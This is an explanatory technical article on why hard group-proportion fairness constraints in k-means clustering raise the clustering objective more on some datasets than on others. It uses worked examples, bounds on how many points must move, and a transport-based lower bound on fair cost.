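# The cost of fairness in k-means clustering: why hard group-proportion constraints raise the objective more on some datasets than on others

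## What does fair k-means require, and how is its price measured?

Clustering sorts objects into groups, called clusters, so that objects in the same cluster resemble one another. The input is a description of each object, with no examples of correct answers and no list of categories. K-means is one of the most widely used forms of clustering.

K-means treats each object as a point whose coordinates are its numerical features. For example, a bank customer described by age, account balance and the length of their last phone call with the bank is a point in three-dimensional space. The arithmetic is the same with fifty features. Similar customers lie close together. The analyst chooses a number k, and the aim is to divide the points into k clusters that are as compact as possible.

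The centre of a cluster is the average of its points, feature by feature. The k-means cost adds up the squared distance from each point to the centre of its cluster:

$$\text{cost}(C_1,\dots,C_k)=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\;\sum_{x\in C_j}\lVert x-\mu_j\rVert^2$$

Here $C_1,\dots,C_k$ are the clusters, $\mu_j$ is the centre of cluster $C_j$, and $\lVert x-\mu_j\rVert^2$ is the squared distance from $x$ to $\mu_j$, which is the sum of the squared differences over all features. A lower objective means tighter clusters. Because distances are squared, distant points weigh heavily, and a point at distance 4 from its centre adds as much as sixteen points at distance 1. Some authors divide the sum by the number of points, which makes no difference when they compare two clusterings of the same data.

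Finding the clustering with the lowest possible k-means objective is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly on every large dataset. Most people use Lloyd's algorithm, which starts from k provisional centres, often data points picked at random, and alternates between two steps. The assignment step puts every point in the cluster with the nearest centre, and the update step moves every centre to the average of its points. Neither step can raise the objective, because the nearest centre minimises a point's squared distance and the average minimises the sum of squared distances within a cluster. The algorithm therefore converges, but a different start sometimes gives a better clustering, so careful analysts run it many times and keep the result with the lowest objective. Unconstrained clustering means k-means without any fairness requirement.

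### Why leaving out the sensitive attribute is not enough

The points are often people. Banks segment customers, schools group students and hospitals sort patients into cohorts. Mantuano, Kammermann and Baumann (2026), in *Fast and effective algorithms for fair clustering at scale*, list lending, recruitment, staff appraisal and college admissions among the uses that directly affect people's lives. Clusters can also affect people indirectly. Chierichetti, Kumar and colleagues (2018) point out in *Fair Clustering Through Fairlets* that engineers often add the cluster number to each record as a feature for a later model, so a lopsided clustering affects that model's output.

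A sensitive attribute is a characteristic such as sex or marital status, and the people who share a value of it form a protected group. Fair clustering leaves this attribute out of the distance calculation, but that alone does not spread the groups evenly, because other features carry much of the same information. Chierichetti and colleagues give the example of height, which is so closely correlated with gender that sorting people by height largely sorts them by gender. Mantuano and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lee and others of a college admissions system, in which removing race from the inputs made the top-ranked pool less diverse and did not raise its academic merit. That system ranked applicants rather than clustering them, but the correlation between features causes the problem in both cases.

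### Balance

Chierichetti and colleagues founded the study of fair clustering with a paper that first appeared in 2017. They started from disparate impact, an idea in US anti-discrimination law that decisions should neither use a protected attribute explicitly nor have results that differ disproportionately between protected groups. For clustering, they took this to mean that each group should have about the same representation in every cluster. They measure this with balance, which for two groups is the size of the smaller group in a cluster divided by the size of the larger. A cluster of 30 women and 60 men has a balance of 0.5, and a cluster of only men has a balance of 0.

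With more than two groups, the balance of a cluster is the smallest ratio between any pair of them, and the balance of a whole clustering is that of its worst cluster:

$$\text{balance}(C_j)=\min_{g\neq g'}\frac{|C_j\cap G_g|}{|C_j\cap G_{g'}|},\qquad \text{balance}(C_1,\dots,C_k)=\min_{j}\,\text{balance}(C_j)$$

where $G_g$ is the set of points in group $g$ and the bars count points. Since the measure is a minimum, a single small cluster can pull it to 0 however even the rest are.

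The dataset balance is the same ratio computed on all the data. One of the bank datasets that Mantuano and colleagues use has 27,214 married and 12,790 single customers, so its balance is 0.47. A sample that also includes divorced customers has 3,010 married, 1,415 single and 575 divorced people, so its balance is 575/3,010, or 0.19. No clustering can have a higher balance than its dataset. If every cluster in the first dataset had more than 0.47 single customers per married one, so would the whole dataset, which contradicts the count.

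The balance of an unconstrained clustering can be far below this ceiling. When Lloyd's algorithm clusters the 40,004 married and single customers without marital status as a feature, the balance is 0.46 with two clusters, almost the maximum, but 0.10 with five and 0.07 with fifteen. A balance of 0.07 means that in some cluster one group outnumbers the other by about fourteen to one.

### What the requirement can look like

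The strictest requirement is perfect fairness, under which every cluster has exactly the group shares of the whole dataset. With two groups this is the same as reaching the dataset balance, but with three it is stricter. In the bank sample with divorced customers, a clustering could have a balance of exactly 0.19 while the share of single people varied from cluster to cluster, because balance depends only on the two groups whose sizes differ most.

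Perfect fairness is sometimes impossible because each cluster must contain a whole number of people from each group. For example, if three groups of seven people are divided into eight clusters, no group can appear in every cluster. For this reason, and because a looser constraint usually raises the k-means objective less, many methods set a target balance below the dataset balance. Mantuano and colleagues get the target by reducing the dataset balance by a fraction between 0 and 1, called the tolerance. For the married and single customers, a tolerance of 0.1 lowers the target from 0.47 to 0.42, and a tolerance of 1 removes the requirement.

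A target can be a hard constraint, which every cluster must meet however much this raises the k-means objective. In *Fair Clustering Under a Bounded Cost*, Esmaeili, Brubach and colleagues (2021) write the usual form as a lower and an upper limit on each group's share of each cluster, such as 40% and 60%. Mantuano and colleagues put their constraint inside the assignment step of Lloyd's algorithm. The step then finds the assignment with the lowest objective that meets the target, so some points are not assigned to their nearest centre.

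The alternative to a hard constraint is a soft penalty, a term added to the k-means objective that grows as the group shares in the clusters drift away from those of the dataset. The analyst multiplies this term by a weight and minimises the total, which discourages unbalanced clusters without forbidding them. The weight is hard to choose because it does not translate directly into a balance. In *Fair Clustering via Alignment*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested a method of this kind on Adult, a standard dataset of US census records, with weights from 5,000 to 14,200. The best balance they got was 0.437, against a dataset balance of 0.494. Someone who needs to guarantee a given proportion in every cluster needs the hard constraint, and the discussion below focuses mainly on how much that constraint raises the objective.

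### The price of fairness

The price of fairness is a ratio:

$$\text{price of fairness}=\frac{\text{cost of the fair clustering}}{\text{cost of the unconstrained clustering}}$$

Subtracting 1 from the price and multiplying by 100 gives the percentage increase in the objective, so a price of 1.15 means a 15% increase. If both clusterings are optimal, the price cannot fall below 1, because the unconstrained search could also have chosen the fair clustering. Esmaeili and colleagues show that the price has no upper limit, using an example in which two groups of points move apart while every cluster must hold equal numbers of both. The unconstrained objective stays the same while the fair objective grows without limit.

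Published figures for the price of fairness are not always directly comparable. Chierichetti and colleagues invert the ratio, so a price of 1.15 becomes 0.87. Esmaeili and colleagues define the k-means cost as the square root of the summed squared distances, so a price of 4 becomes 2.

Both costs must also come from the same features, on the same scale, with the same k. Kim and colleagues clustered a census sample of 20,000 people twice, once after giving every feature the same mean and spread, and once after also rescaling each point to length 1. The unconstrained cost per point was 28.809 in the first run and 0.403 in the second. Their fair algorithm cost 33.472 and 0.477, which gives prices of 1.16 and 1.18. Dividing the fair cost from the first run by the unconstrained cost from the second would give a meaningless ratio of 83. Scaling can also change a correctly computed price, because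 it changes which points are close together. On Adult, the same algorithm has a price of 1.16 without the length rescaling and 1.11 with it.

Comparing clusterings with different k is similarly misleading, because more clusters nearly always lower the k-means objective. On the married and single bank customers, the unconstrained objective is 2,396 with two clusters and 678 with fifteen. A fair clustering into two clusters has an objective of 2,397, which is almost the same as the unconstrained value for two clusters but 3.5 times the value for fifteen.

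### Eight points on a line

A small example illustrates all of this. Eight people are on a line at positions 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 7, 8 and 9, with group A at 0, 2, 4 and 8 and group B at 1, 3, 7 and 9. The dataset balance is 1, and k is 2.

If Lloyd's algorithm starts with centres at 3 and 4, the points 0 to 3 join the left centre and the points 4, 7, 8 and 9 join the right one. The centres then move to the averages, 1.5 and 7. The squared distances add up to 2.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 2.25 = 5 in the left cluster and 9 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 14 in the right one, for a total of 19. The point at 4 is now 2.5 away from the left centre and 3 away from the right one, so it joins the left cluster in the next assignment step. The centres move to 2 and 8, and after that nothing changes. The sum is now 10 on the left and 2 on the right, and no division into two clusters has a lower total than 12.

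This clustering has three As and two Bs on the left, a balance of 2/3, and one A and two Bs on the right, a balance of 1/2. Its overall balance is the lower of the two, 1/2. Perfect fairness requires as many As as Bs in each cluster, and moving the A at 4 to the right achieves this with the smallest increase in the k-means objective. The result is a clustering that Lloyd's algorithm passed through earlier, with an objective of 19. No fair clustering does better, because equal numbers of As and Bs force cluster sizes of four and four or two and six. Cutting the line in the middle gives the lowest objective of any four-four split, and every two-six split has an objective above 31. The price of fairness is 19/12, or 1.58, and the 58% increase comes from assigning one point to a centre other than its nearest.

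If the people stay at the same positions but group A is now at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and group B at 4, 7, 8 and 9, the unconstrained clustering doesn't change, because it ignores group membership, and its objective is still 12. The perfectly fair clustering with the lowest objective puts 0 and 4 in one cluster and the other six people in the other, for an objective of 8 + 58 = 66.

| Groups | Clustering | Clusters | Balance | Cost | Price |
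|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | Unconstrained | {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} and {7, 8, 9} | 1/2 | 12 | |
| Alternating | Perfectly fair | {0, 1, 2, 3} and {4, 7, 8, 9} | 1 | 19 | 1.58 |
| Side by side | Unconstrained | {0, 1, 2, 3, 4} and {7, 8, 9} | 0 | 12 | |
| Side by side | Perfectly fair | {0, 4} and {1, 2, 3, 7, 8, 9} | 1 | 66 | 5.50 |

The two cases have the same positions, number of clusters and dataset balance, but the price rises from 1.58 to 5.5.

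Results on larger data vary just as widely. Using two relatives of k-means that work with unsquared distances, Chierichetti and colleagues found that requiring balanced clusters raised the clustering cost on all three of their datasets. Two years later, Kleindessner, Samadi and colleagues (2019) reported in *Guarantees for Spectral Clustering with Fairness Constraints* that more proportional clusters often brought only a minimal increase in clustering cost on real data, which surprised them. However, their method groups the nodes of a network and does not guarantee a fair result.

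Mantuano and colleagues built two small artificial datasets that give the cleanest comparison for k-means itself. Each has 21 points, two features and three groups of seven, and in each they asked for three clusters with a balance of 1. The objective rose from 1.157 to 1.173 on one dataset, a price of 1.01, and from 0.868 to 2.859 on the other, a price of 3.29. An exact solver certified both fair objective values as the lowest possible, so a poor algorithm cannot explain the difference.

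## How many points must change cluster, and what does each change cost?

Fairness constraints can raise the k-means objective by very different amounts on two datasets of the same size. If we keep the centres of the unconstrained clustering fixed and reassign points until every cluster has the required group shares, the objective rises by the number of reassigned points times the average increase per point. The minimum number of reassigned points depends only on how the groups are spread over the clusters. The increase from reassigning a point depends on the distance between the two centres and on where the point lies between them.

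### The number of points that must move

Suppose there are two groups with $n_0$ and $n_1$ points. Let $p_j$ be the fraction of the first group that falls in cluster $j$, and $q_j$ the fraction of the second group. The group gap is half the sum of the differences:

$$\text{gap}=\frac12\sum_{j=1}^{k}|p_j-q_j|$$

The gap is 0 when both groups are spread over the clusters in the same proportions and 1 when they share no cluster. A clustering is perfectly fair exactly when the gap is 0, and making it fair requires reassigning at least $\min(n_0,n_1)\times\text{gap}$ points.

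The eight people on a line provide a check. When the groups alternate, one unconstrained cluster holds 3/4 of group A and 1/2 of group B, so the gap is 1/4 and 4 × 1/4 = 1 point must move. When the groups sit side by side, the left cluster holds all of A and 1/4 of B, so the gap is 3/4 and three points must move. In both cases, the fair clustering with the lowest k-means objective moves exactly that many points.

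To prove the formula, let $r_j$ be the fraction of each group in cluster $j$ after the reassignment, which perfect fairness makes the same for both groups. The first group's count in cluster $j$ has to go from $n_0p_j$ to $n_0r_j$. One reassigned point lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1, so it closes at most 2 units of the total difference, and at least $\frac{n_0}{2}\sum_j|p_j-r_j|$ points of the first group must move. The same holds for the second group. Adding the two gives

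$$\text{moves}\;\ge\;\frac{n_0}{2}\sum_j|p_j-r_j|+\frac{n_1}{2}\sum_j|r_j-q_j|\;\ge\;\frac{\min(n_0,n_1)}{2}\sum_j|p_j-q_j|$$

The last step follows from the triangle inequality, since the distance from $p_j$ to $q_j$ through $r_j$ is at least the direct distance. We can achieve this minimum by reassigning only members of the smaller group until its fractions match the larger group's. The required counts are rarely whole numbers, so the match is only accurate to within about one data point per cluster.

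The same argument applies to more than two groups, but finding the minimum then requires searching for the common fractions $r_j$ that need the fewest moves in total across all groups. *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) gives the same expression for the lowest error rate of a classifier that must assign each label to the same fraction of every group, when the true labels contain no noise.

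The fair clustering with the lowest k-means objective may move more points than fairness requires. Suppose a dataset has ten As and twenty Bs, with six As and ten Bs in the left cluster and four As and ten Bs in the right. Moving one A to the right makes the clusters fair, with five As and ten Bs in each. Moving two Bs to the left also works, leaving six As and twelve Bs on the left and four As and eight Bs on the right. If all six As on the left are deep inside their cluster and two Bs on the right are near the boundary, moving the two Bs raises the objective less than moving one A.

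### The cost of one move

Let a point $x$ go from the cluster with centre $a$ to the cluster with centre $b$, with both centres fixed. The squared length of $x$ cancels, and the increase in the objective is

$$\lVert x-b\rVert^2-\lVert x-a\rVert^2=2\,(a-b)\cdot\Big(x-\frac{a+b}{2}\Big)=2Dh$$

where $D$ is the distance between the centres and $h$ is the distance from $x$ to the plane midway between them. A point on that plane moves for free. A point at its own centre has $h=D/2$ and costs $D^2$. Only the position of $x$ along the line joining the centres matters, so two people who differ enormously in other directions cost the same.

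The formula also shows why one long move can raise the objective more than two short ones. Suppose three centres lie on a line at 0, 10 and 20, and group A has one member too many in the first cluster and one too few in the third. Moving group A's point at 4.9 straight to the third cluster raises the objective by 2 × 20 × 5.1 = 204. If group A also has a point at 14.9, that point can move from the middle cluster to the third, and the point at 4.9 can take its place in the middle. Each of these moves raises the objective by 2 × 10 × 0.1 = 2, for a total of 4.

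Reassigning a point raises the objective in proportion to $h$, so reassigning points near the boundary raises it least. *Recursively-Regular Subdivisions and Applications* (2013) and *Good Clusterings Have Large Volume* (2017) both restate an older theorem that makes this exact. For fixed centres and cluster sizes, flat boundaries separate the clusters in the assignment with the lowest objective. Each boundary is perpendicular to the line between two centres, as in ordinary k-means, but shifted away from the midpoint. Under perfect fairness, the theorem applies to each group separately, because once the common fractions are set, each group has its own counts to fill. Each group therefore has its own shifted boundaries. With two clusters, a point from group A and a point from group B at the same spot between the two boundaries end up in different clusters only because they belong to different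 groups.

In *A Computational Approach to Improving Fairness in K-means Clustering*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) developed two quick methods that run ordinary k-means and then switch points between the clusters with the most lopsided group ratios until the ratios come close to that of the whole dataset. One method picks the points nearest to the other cluster's centre, and the other picks points whose nearest neighbours belong to a mixture of clusters.

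They tested the methods on seven small datasets of 145 to 1,473 records and reported a minimal effect on quality, which they measured as the share of the total squared distance that lies between clusters. The k-means objective is the remaining share, which lies within clusters, so we can calculate from their figures how much the objective rises. With the nearest-centre method, it rises by a factor of 1.01 to 1.04 on four datasets and 1.14 on a fifth, a survey of university students. On data about hepatitis C patients, the quality measure falls from 84.96% to 79.93%, so the share within clusters rises from 15.04% to 20.07%, a factor of 1.33.

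The hepatitis result is odd because the clustering was already nearly fair. Its score on the index that Zhou and colleagues use, where 0 is perfectly fair, went from 0.03 to 0.02. With 615 patients, that change requires at most about six well-chosen moves, so the method must have moved some very distant points or many more points than it needed to. On the seventh dataset, of secondary school students, the objective fell by 9% as the clusters became fairer, which can only happen if the initial k-means run was poor.

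### What changes when the centres move

After a reassignment, the centres are no longer the averages of their clusters, and recomputing them lowers the objective. $2Dh$ is therefore an upper limit on the increase. In the alternating version of the eight-point example, the A at 4 moves from the centre at 2 to the centre at 8. With $D = 6$ and $h = 1$, the formula gives an increase of 12, but the objective rises by only 7, from 12 to 19.

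For a single point there is an exact expression, which *Worst-Case and Smoothed Analysis of the Hartigan-Wong Method for k-Means Clustering* (2023) states for a well-known alternative to Lloyd's algorithm. If the clusters have $n_a$ and $n_b$ points before the move, the change in the objective is

$$\frac{n_b}{n_b+1}\lVert x-b\rVert^2-\frac{n_a}{n_a-1}\lVert x-a\rVert^2$$

The first weight is below 1 because the new centre shifts towards $x$ when $x$ arrives. The second is above 1 because $x$ has been pulling its old centre towards itself, so its distance from that centre is too small a measure of how badly it fits, as *A Batched Hartigan's k-Means Clustering* (2026) explains. For the A at 4, this gives 3/4 × 16 − 5/4 × 4 = 7, which is the true increase in the objective. Clément and Steinerberger (2026) note in *An effective variant of the Hartigan k-means algorithm* that switching a point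 exactly halfway between two centres lowers the objective, although Lloyd's algorithm gives no reason to move it. A few of the moves that fairness requires can therefore lower the objective.

Recomputing the centres can even change which points are best to move. In the side-by-side version of the eight people, with the centres fixed at 2 and 8, the way to reach perfect fairness that adds least to the objective is to move the As at 2 and 3 to the right and the B at 7 to the left, which adds 84. Moving the As at 1, 2 and 3 to the right adds 108. After the centres are recomputed, the first choice has an objective of 67 and the second has 66, the lowest possible.

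### Two clusters of 500 points

A larger example shows how the number of moves and the increase in the objective per move combine. It has 1,000 points, split evenly between groups A and B and also between two clusters. The cluster centres are 10 apart, and the average squared distance from a point to its centre is 1, so the unconstrained objective is 1 per point. Group A has 55% of its members in the left cluster and 45% in the right, and group B has the reverse.

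The gap is 0.1, so 500 × 0.1 = 50 points must move. Suppose the analyst ignores position and swaps 25 random As from the left cluster with 25 random Bs from the right. The average position of a random member is its cluster's centre, which is 5 units from the plane midway between the two centres, so each move adds 2 × 10 × 5 = 100 to the objective on average. Fifty moves add 5,000, which raises the objective per point from 1 to 6. Each cluster now has 25 points from a cluster 10 units away, and they shift its centre by 0.5. Recomputing the centres lowers the objective per point to about 5.75.

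If a random fraction $f$ of each cluster's points swaps clusters, the cost per point rises by $fD^2$ with fixed centres and by $f(1-f)D^2$ with recomputed ones. Here $f$ is 0.05. If the centres are 2 apart instead of 10, with the same number of moves and the same group shares, the rise is 0.05 × 0.95 × 4 = 0.19, so the cost is at most about 1.19.

Both figures are upper limits, since an analyst would swap points near the boundary. This helps less when the clusters are far apart. If each cluster's points are normally distributed with variance 1 along the line between the centres, the 25 As and 25 Bs closest to the midway plane are still 3.2 away from it on average. The objective per point is then about 4.1, which is lower than 5.75 but still a fourfold rise to correct a 55/45 split.

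When the two clusters have 90/10 and 10/90 group splits, the gap is 0.8 and 400 points must move. Swapping points at random with the centres fixed gives an objective of 41 per point. Recomputing the centres lowers this to 25, close to the 26 from putting all 1,000 points in one cluster. The fixed-centre calculation is accurate enough when few points move, but here it greatly overstates the increase because recomputing brings the two centres almost together.

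| Centres apart | Split of each group | Points that must move | Cost per point, centres fixed | Cost per point, centres recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55/45 and 45/55 | 50 | 6.00 | 5.75 |
| 2 | 55/45 and 45/55 | 50 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
| 10 | 90/10 and 10/90 | 400 | 41 | 25 |

The table assumes random swaps in equal numbers from both sides.

### Counting changes on real data

In *Making Existing Clusterings Fairer*, Davidson and Ravi (2020) start from a finished clustering and look for the smallest change that makes it fairer. They minimise the total penalty for reassigned points, which equals the number of moves when every penalty is 1. For one protected group, they proved that an ordinary linear programming solver finds the best answer, which let the method handle 300,000 points on a laptop in under five minutes.

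Their main example is the Adult census data, with 48,842 people of whom 33.2% are women. They ran k-means 1,000 times with five clusters and kept the best result, in which the share of women ranges from 12% in the smallest cluster to 51% in the largest. Applying the count formula to their published shares and sizes gives a gap of about 0.33, so roughly 5,300 people, or 11% of the dataset, would have to change cluster for perfect fairness.

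Davidson and Ravi's strictest requirement is that every cluster contain the same number of women, whatever its size. They show that the minimum number of women who must move is the sum of each cluster's excess over that number, about 7,600 on the Adult dataset. Meeting this requirement would leave the smallest cluster with more women than men, so the clusters would not be proportional.

In the experiment, Davidson and Ravi asked for 45% to 55% women in the two clusters with the best-paid people and let the share of women in the other three change by up to 15 percentage points. The k-means objective rose by only 2%. Moving about 4,000 women out of the largest cluster would have met these limits, but the published cluster sizes before and after imply that at least 11,100 people changed cluster. This may be because the method minimised an estimate of the increase in the objective instead of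 the number of people moved. The penalty for moving a point is its average distance to all the centres minus its distance to its own centre, regardless of which cluster the point joins. The largest cluster also finished with 25% women, well below the 36% minimum, so the 2% is weak evidence of how much a hard constraint raises the objective.

When they also required the clusters to keep their original sizes, the objective rose by 15.4%. Part of this increase occurs because more points must move. Only the smaller group has to move if cluster sizes can change, but if sizes are fixed, every woman who enters a cluster must replace a man, so the minimum number of moves rises to $2n_0n_1/(n_0+n_1)$ times the gap. On Adult, this raises the minimum from about 5,300 moves to about 7,100. The rest of the increase must come from moves that raise the objective more on average.

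Balancing several attributes at once can raise the objective by more than the sum of the increases from balancing each one alone. Davidson and Ravi clustered 300,000 New York Times articles by their words and balanced the articles containing a given word across ten clusters. Balancing "female" raised the objective by 1.3% and "black" by 1.9%, but balancing both raised it by 5.9%.

*Towards Fair Representation* (Chakraborty, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) measures the distance between two clusterings as the number of pairs of points that are together in one and apart in the other. Its closest fair clustering problem is to find the perfectly fair clustering at the smallest distance from a given one. Moving one point between two clusters of 500 changes 999 pairs.

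When the two groups are equally large, they find the exact closest fair clustering quickly. Otherwise the problem is NP-hard, and their fast algorithms find a fair clustering whose distance from the original is at most 17 times the smallest possible if the larger group's size is a whole-number multiple of the smaller's, and at most 33 times if not. In *Generalizing Fair Clustering to Multiple Groups* (2025), Chakraborty and colleagues proved that with three or more groups the problem is NP-hard even when all groups have the same size. Later work uses the closest fair clustering as a step towards merging several clusterings into one. However, this distance counts pairs of points and ignores their positions, and the number of clusters can change, so even a fair clustering at a small distance can have a much higher k-means objective.

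In *How Much Does Cluster Fairness Cost?*, Karra, Vardakas and colleagues match the clusters before and after a fairness method by their overlap and count the points that changed cluster. They then measure how far each of these points would have had to move in feature space to reach the plane midway between its old and new centres. This distance is the $h$ of the cost formula, although they interpret it as the smallest change in a person's features that would justify the new cluster.

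On each of four datasets, Karra and colleagues compared a method for proportional groups with one for equal cost, which aims for the same average squared distance to the centre in both groups. They used samples of 1,000 people from Adult, a credit card dataset and the bank marketing data, plus 600 students. The protected attribute was sex for Adult and the students, and marital status for the other two. The equal-cost method generally moved fewer points, but those points were further from the boundary on average. Karra and colleagues report the count and the average distance separately, so the comparison does not show which requirement raises the k-means objective more.

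Karra and colleagues also split each distance among the features on Adult with five clusters, and marital status had the largest share in every case. Under proportional groups, it accounts for 35.8% of the change for women and 53.81% for men. Under equal cost, it accounts for 55.34% for women and 48.69% for men. The algorithm never used sex as a feature, so they conclude that marital status acts as a proxy for it.

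The shortest path to the plane midway between two cluster centres runs parallel to the line joining them, so a feature's share of the change equals its share of the squared distance between the centres. This share is the same for everyone who moves between the same two clusters. The percentages therefore seem to show only that the clusters on Adult differ mostly by marital status. If men and women also differ in marital status, as their results suggest, mixing the sexes means moving people along the feature that most separates the clusters.

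With more than two clusters, the distances can also understate how much a person's features would have to change. *Counterfactuals for Feature-Weighted Clustering* (Fawley and de Amorim, 2026) shows that a point that crosses the plane between two centres may not land in the intended cluster, because a third centre may be closer. This doesn't affect the k-means calculation, since reassigning a point from one centre to another raises the objective by $2Dh$ wherever the other centres are.

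## What sets the lowest cost that a perfectly fair clustering can reach?

Counting the moves away from an existing clustering gives an upper limit on how much fairness raises the cost, because a better choice of centres might achieve fairness at a lower cost. There is also a lower limit that holds for any choice of centres. It follows from a theorem that Kim and colleagues proved for two protected groups, which splits the cost of any perfectly fair clustering into two terms. Adding clusters can reduce one term to zero, but the other has a minimum that depends only on where the points in the two groups lie.

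### Pairing the groups

Suppose groups A and B have the same number of members. Every cluster of a perfectly fair clustering then holds as many As as Bs, so we can pair each A with a B from the same cluster and have nobody left over. Take one such pair, $x$ and $y$, in a cluster with centre $\mu$, and let $m=(x+y)/2$ be their midpoint. The step from $m$ to $x$ is the exact opposite of the step from $m$ to $y$, so the cross terms cancel when we expand the squares:

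$$\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2+\lVert y-\mu\rVert^2=\tfrac12\lVert x-y\rVert^2+2\lVert m-\mu\rVert^2$$

Dividing by 2 gives the cost per person, and averaging over all pairs gives the mean cost of the clustering:

$$\text{mean cost}=\text{average over pairs of}\;\Big(\tfrac14\lVert x-y\rVert^2+\lVert m-\mu\rVert^2\Big)$$

The average of $\lVert x-y\rVert^2$ is the transport cost of the pairing. The second term is the ordinary k-means cost of the pairs' midpoints.

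The eight people on a line illustrate this split. When the groups alternate, the best fair clustering is {0, 1, 2, 3} and {4, 7, 8, 9}, with a total cost of 19. If we pair 0 with 1, 2 with 3, 4 with 7 and 8 with 9, the squared distances within pairs are 1, 1, 9 and 1, and the transport part is half their sum, or 6. The midpoints are 0.5, 2.5, 5.5 and 8.5, and the midpoint part is twice the sum of their squared distances to the cluster centres, 1.5 and 7, or 13. If we instead pair 0 with 3 and 1 with 2, the transport part rises to 10 and the midpoint part falls to 9. The total is still 19 because the clusters have not changed.

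Conversely, any pairing of As with Bs and any k centres give a perfectly fair clustering if both members of each pair go into the cluster whose centre is nearest to their midpoint, because each cluster then has as many As as Bs. A search over all pairings and all centres therefore covers every fair clustering without a separate fairness constraint. Kim and colleagues built an algorithm that alternates between searching for pairings and searching for centres.

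The pairing with the lowest transport cost does not always give the best clustering, because its midpoints may be badly scattered. In an example from Kim and colleagues with four points per group and two clusters, matching the groups first and clustering afterwards gave a cost of 10.22, while choosing the pairs together with the centres gave 9.82.

### Groups of unequal size

Ten As and twenty Bs can't all be paired one to one, but they can be paired fractionally. Each group gets a total weight of 1, so each A weighs 1/10 and each B 1/20, and an A can divide its weight between several Bs. The weights inside a fair cluster can always be matched this way, because the cluster holds the same fraction of both groups. Kim and colleagues spread each A's weight evenly over all the Bs in its cluster.

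Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the two groups' shares of the dataset. The weighted average $z=p_0x+p_1y$ takes over the role of the midpoint. Since $x-z=p_1(x-y)$ and $y-z=-p_0(x-y)$, the cross terms cancel again:

$$p_0\lVert x-\mu\rVert^2+p_1\lVert y-\mu\rVert^2=p_0p_1\lVert x-y\rVert^2+\lVert z-\mu\rVert^2$$

The coefficient is $p_0p_1^2+p_1p_0^2=p_0p_1$, which is 1/4 for equal groups. Kim and colleagues print $2p_0p_1$ in their theorem for unequal groups, but that gives 1/2 for equal groups, which contradicts their equal-size theorem. All the figures below therefore use $p_0p_1$.

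The coefficient shrinks when one group is small. It is 0.22 for sex in the Adult census data, where a third of the people are women. It is 0.054 for a dataset Mantuano and colleagues use of sensor readings from a water treatment plant, where 5.8% of the readings come from periods when the plant was under cyber attack. At the same transport cost, a group of this size would raise the mean cost about a fifth as much as a group that made up half the data.

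### The floor

The squared Wasserstein-2 distance between two groups, $W^2$, is the lowest transport cost of any pairing, fractional pairings included. Because the second term in the decomposition can never be negative, every perfectly fair clustering satisfies

$$\text{mean cost}\;\ge\;p_0p_1\,W^2$$

The lower bound on the right-hand side does not depend on k, whereas the cost of an unconstrained clustering falls to 0 once every point has its own cluster.

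The lower bound can be computed without any clustering, by finding the pairing of A and B points with the smallest total squared distance. This is a linear program, which standard software solves exactly in time that grows roughly with the cube of the number of points. When the points lie on a line, the best pairing simply matches the lowest A with the lowest B, the next lowest with the next lowest, and so on. For the eight people, the squared distances add up to 12 when the groups alternate and to 124 when they sit side by side. Half of each sum gives lower bounds of 6 and 62 on the total k-means objective.

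The group averages alone give a rougher lower bound. The average of $x-y$ over the pairs equals the difference between the two group averages whatever the pairing, and the average of a square is never smaller than the square of the average. So $W^2$ is at least the squared distance between the group averages, with equality when one group is an exact shifted copy of the other. In the side-by-side case the averages are 1.5 and 7, so the bound is 60.5, close to the true floor of 62. In the alternating case they are 3.5 and 5, so the bound is 4.5, compared with a true floor of 6. The bound can be computed in seconds for a million records, but it is zero whenever the groups have the same average, even if their shapes differ.

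A fair clustering reaches the floor when every midpoint coincides with a centre. With two equal groups, this happens at the latest when each pair has its own cluster, which is also the largest number of clusters that perfect fairness allows. With unequal groups, it may never happen if each person must belong to a single cluster. Suppose one A is at 0 and two Bs are at −1 and 1. The only perfectly fair clustering is a single cluster, with a total cost of 2. The floor is 3 × 2/9 × 1 = 2/3, and only a clustering that put half of the A with each B would attain it. The inequality still holds when people can't be split, but here it is not tight.

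### The ceiling

A single cluster containing every point is always perfectly fair. Its mean cost is the total variance, which is the average squared distance from a point to the dataset's mean. Splitting a cluster never raises the k-means cost, so if a fair clustering into k clusters exists, the best one costs no more than the total variance.

With everyone in one cluster, the decomposition splits the total variance into $p_0p_1W^2$ and the variance of the midpoints of the pairing that minimizes total squared distance. Using more clusters while keeping them perfectly fair can reduce only the second part. For the eight people, the squared distances to the mean sum to 79.5. When the groups alternate, the midpoints account for 73.5 of this, so a fair clustering can remove up to 92% of the variation. When the groups sit side by side, the midpoints are 2, 4, 5 and 6 and account for 17.5, or 22%.

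| k | Unconstrained | Fair, alternating | Price | Fair, side by side | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 79.5 | 79.5 | 1.00 | 79.5 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 12 | 19 | 1.58 | 66 | 5.50 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 10 | 2.22 | 63 | 14.00 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 2.00 | 62 | 20.67 |

All the fair costs in the table are the lowest possible, and both columns end exactly at their floors. The price of fairness tends to rise with k because the fair cost levels off while the unconstrained cost falls toward 0. But in the alternating case the price falls from 2.22 to 2.00 between three and four clusters, because the fourth cluster helps the fair clustering more than the unconstrained one.

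### Why the price has no upper limit

The floor explains the example of Esmaeili and colleagues, in which the price of fairness grows without limit as two groups move apart. If all of group A is at 0 and all of group B is at 10, with equal numbers in each, the unconstrained cost with two clusters is 0. In a perfectly fair clustering every pair has one member at each end, so every midpoint and every centre is at 5, and the cost is 100/4 = 25 per point. This holds for every k, so the floor equals the ceiling and adding clusters does not lower the cost.

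The ratio of fair cost to unconstrained cost is undefined here because it divides 25 by 0. If each group instead has variance 1 around its own location, the unconstrained cost with two clusters is at most 1. The bound from the group averages still keeps the fair cost at 25 or more, so the ratio is at least 25. If the groups are 100 apart instead of 10, the ratio is at least 2,500.

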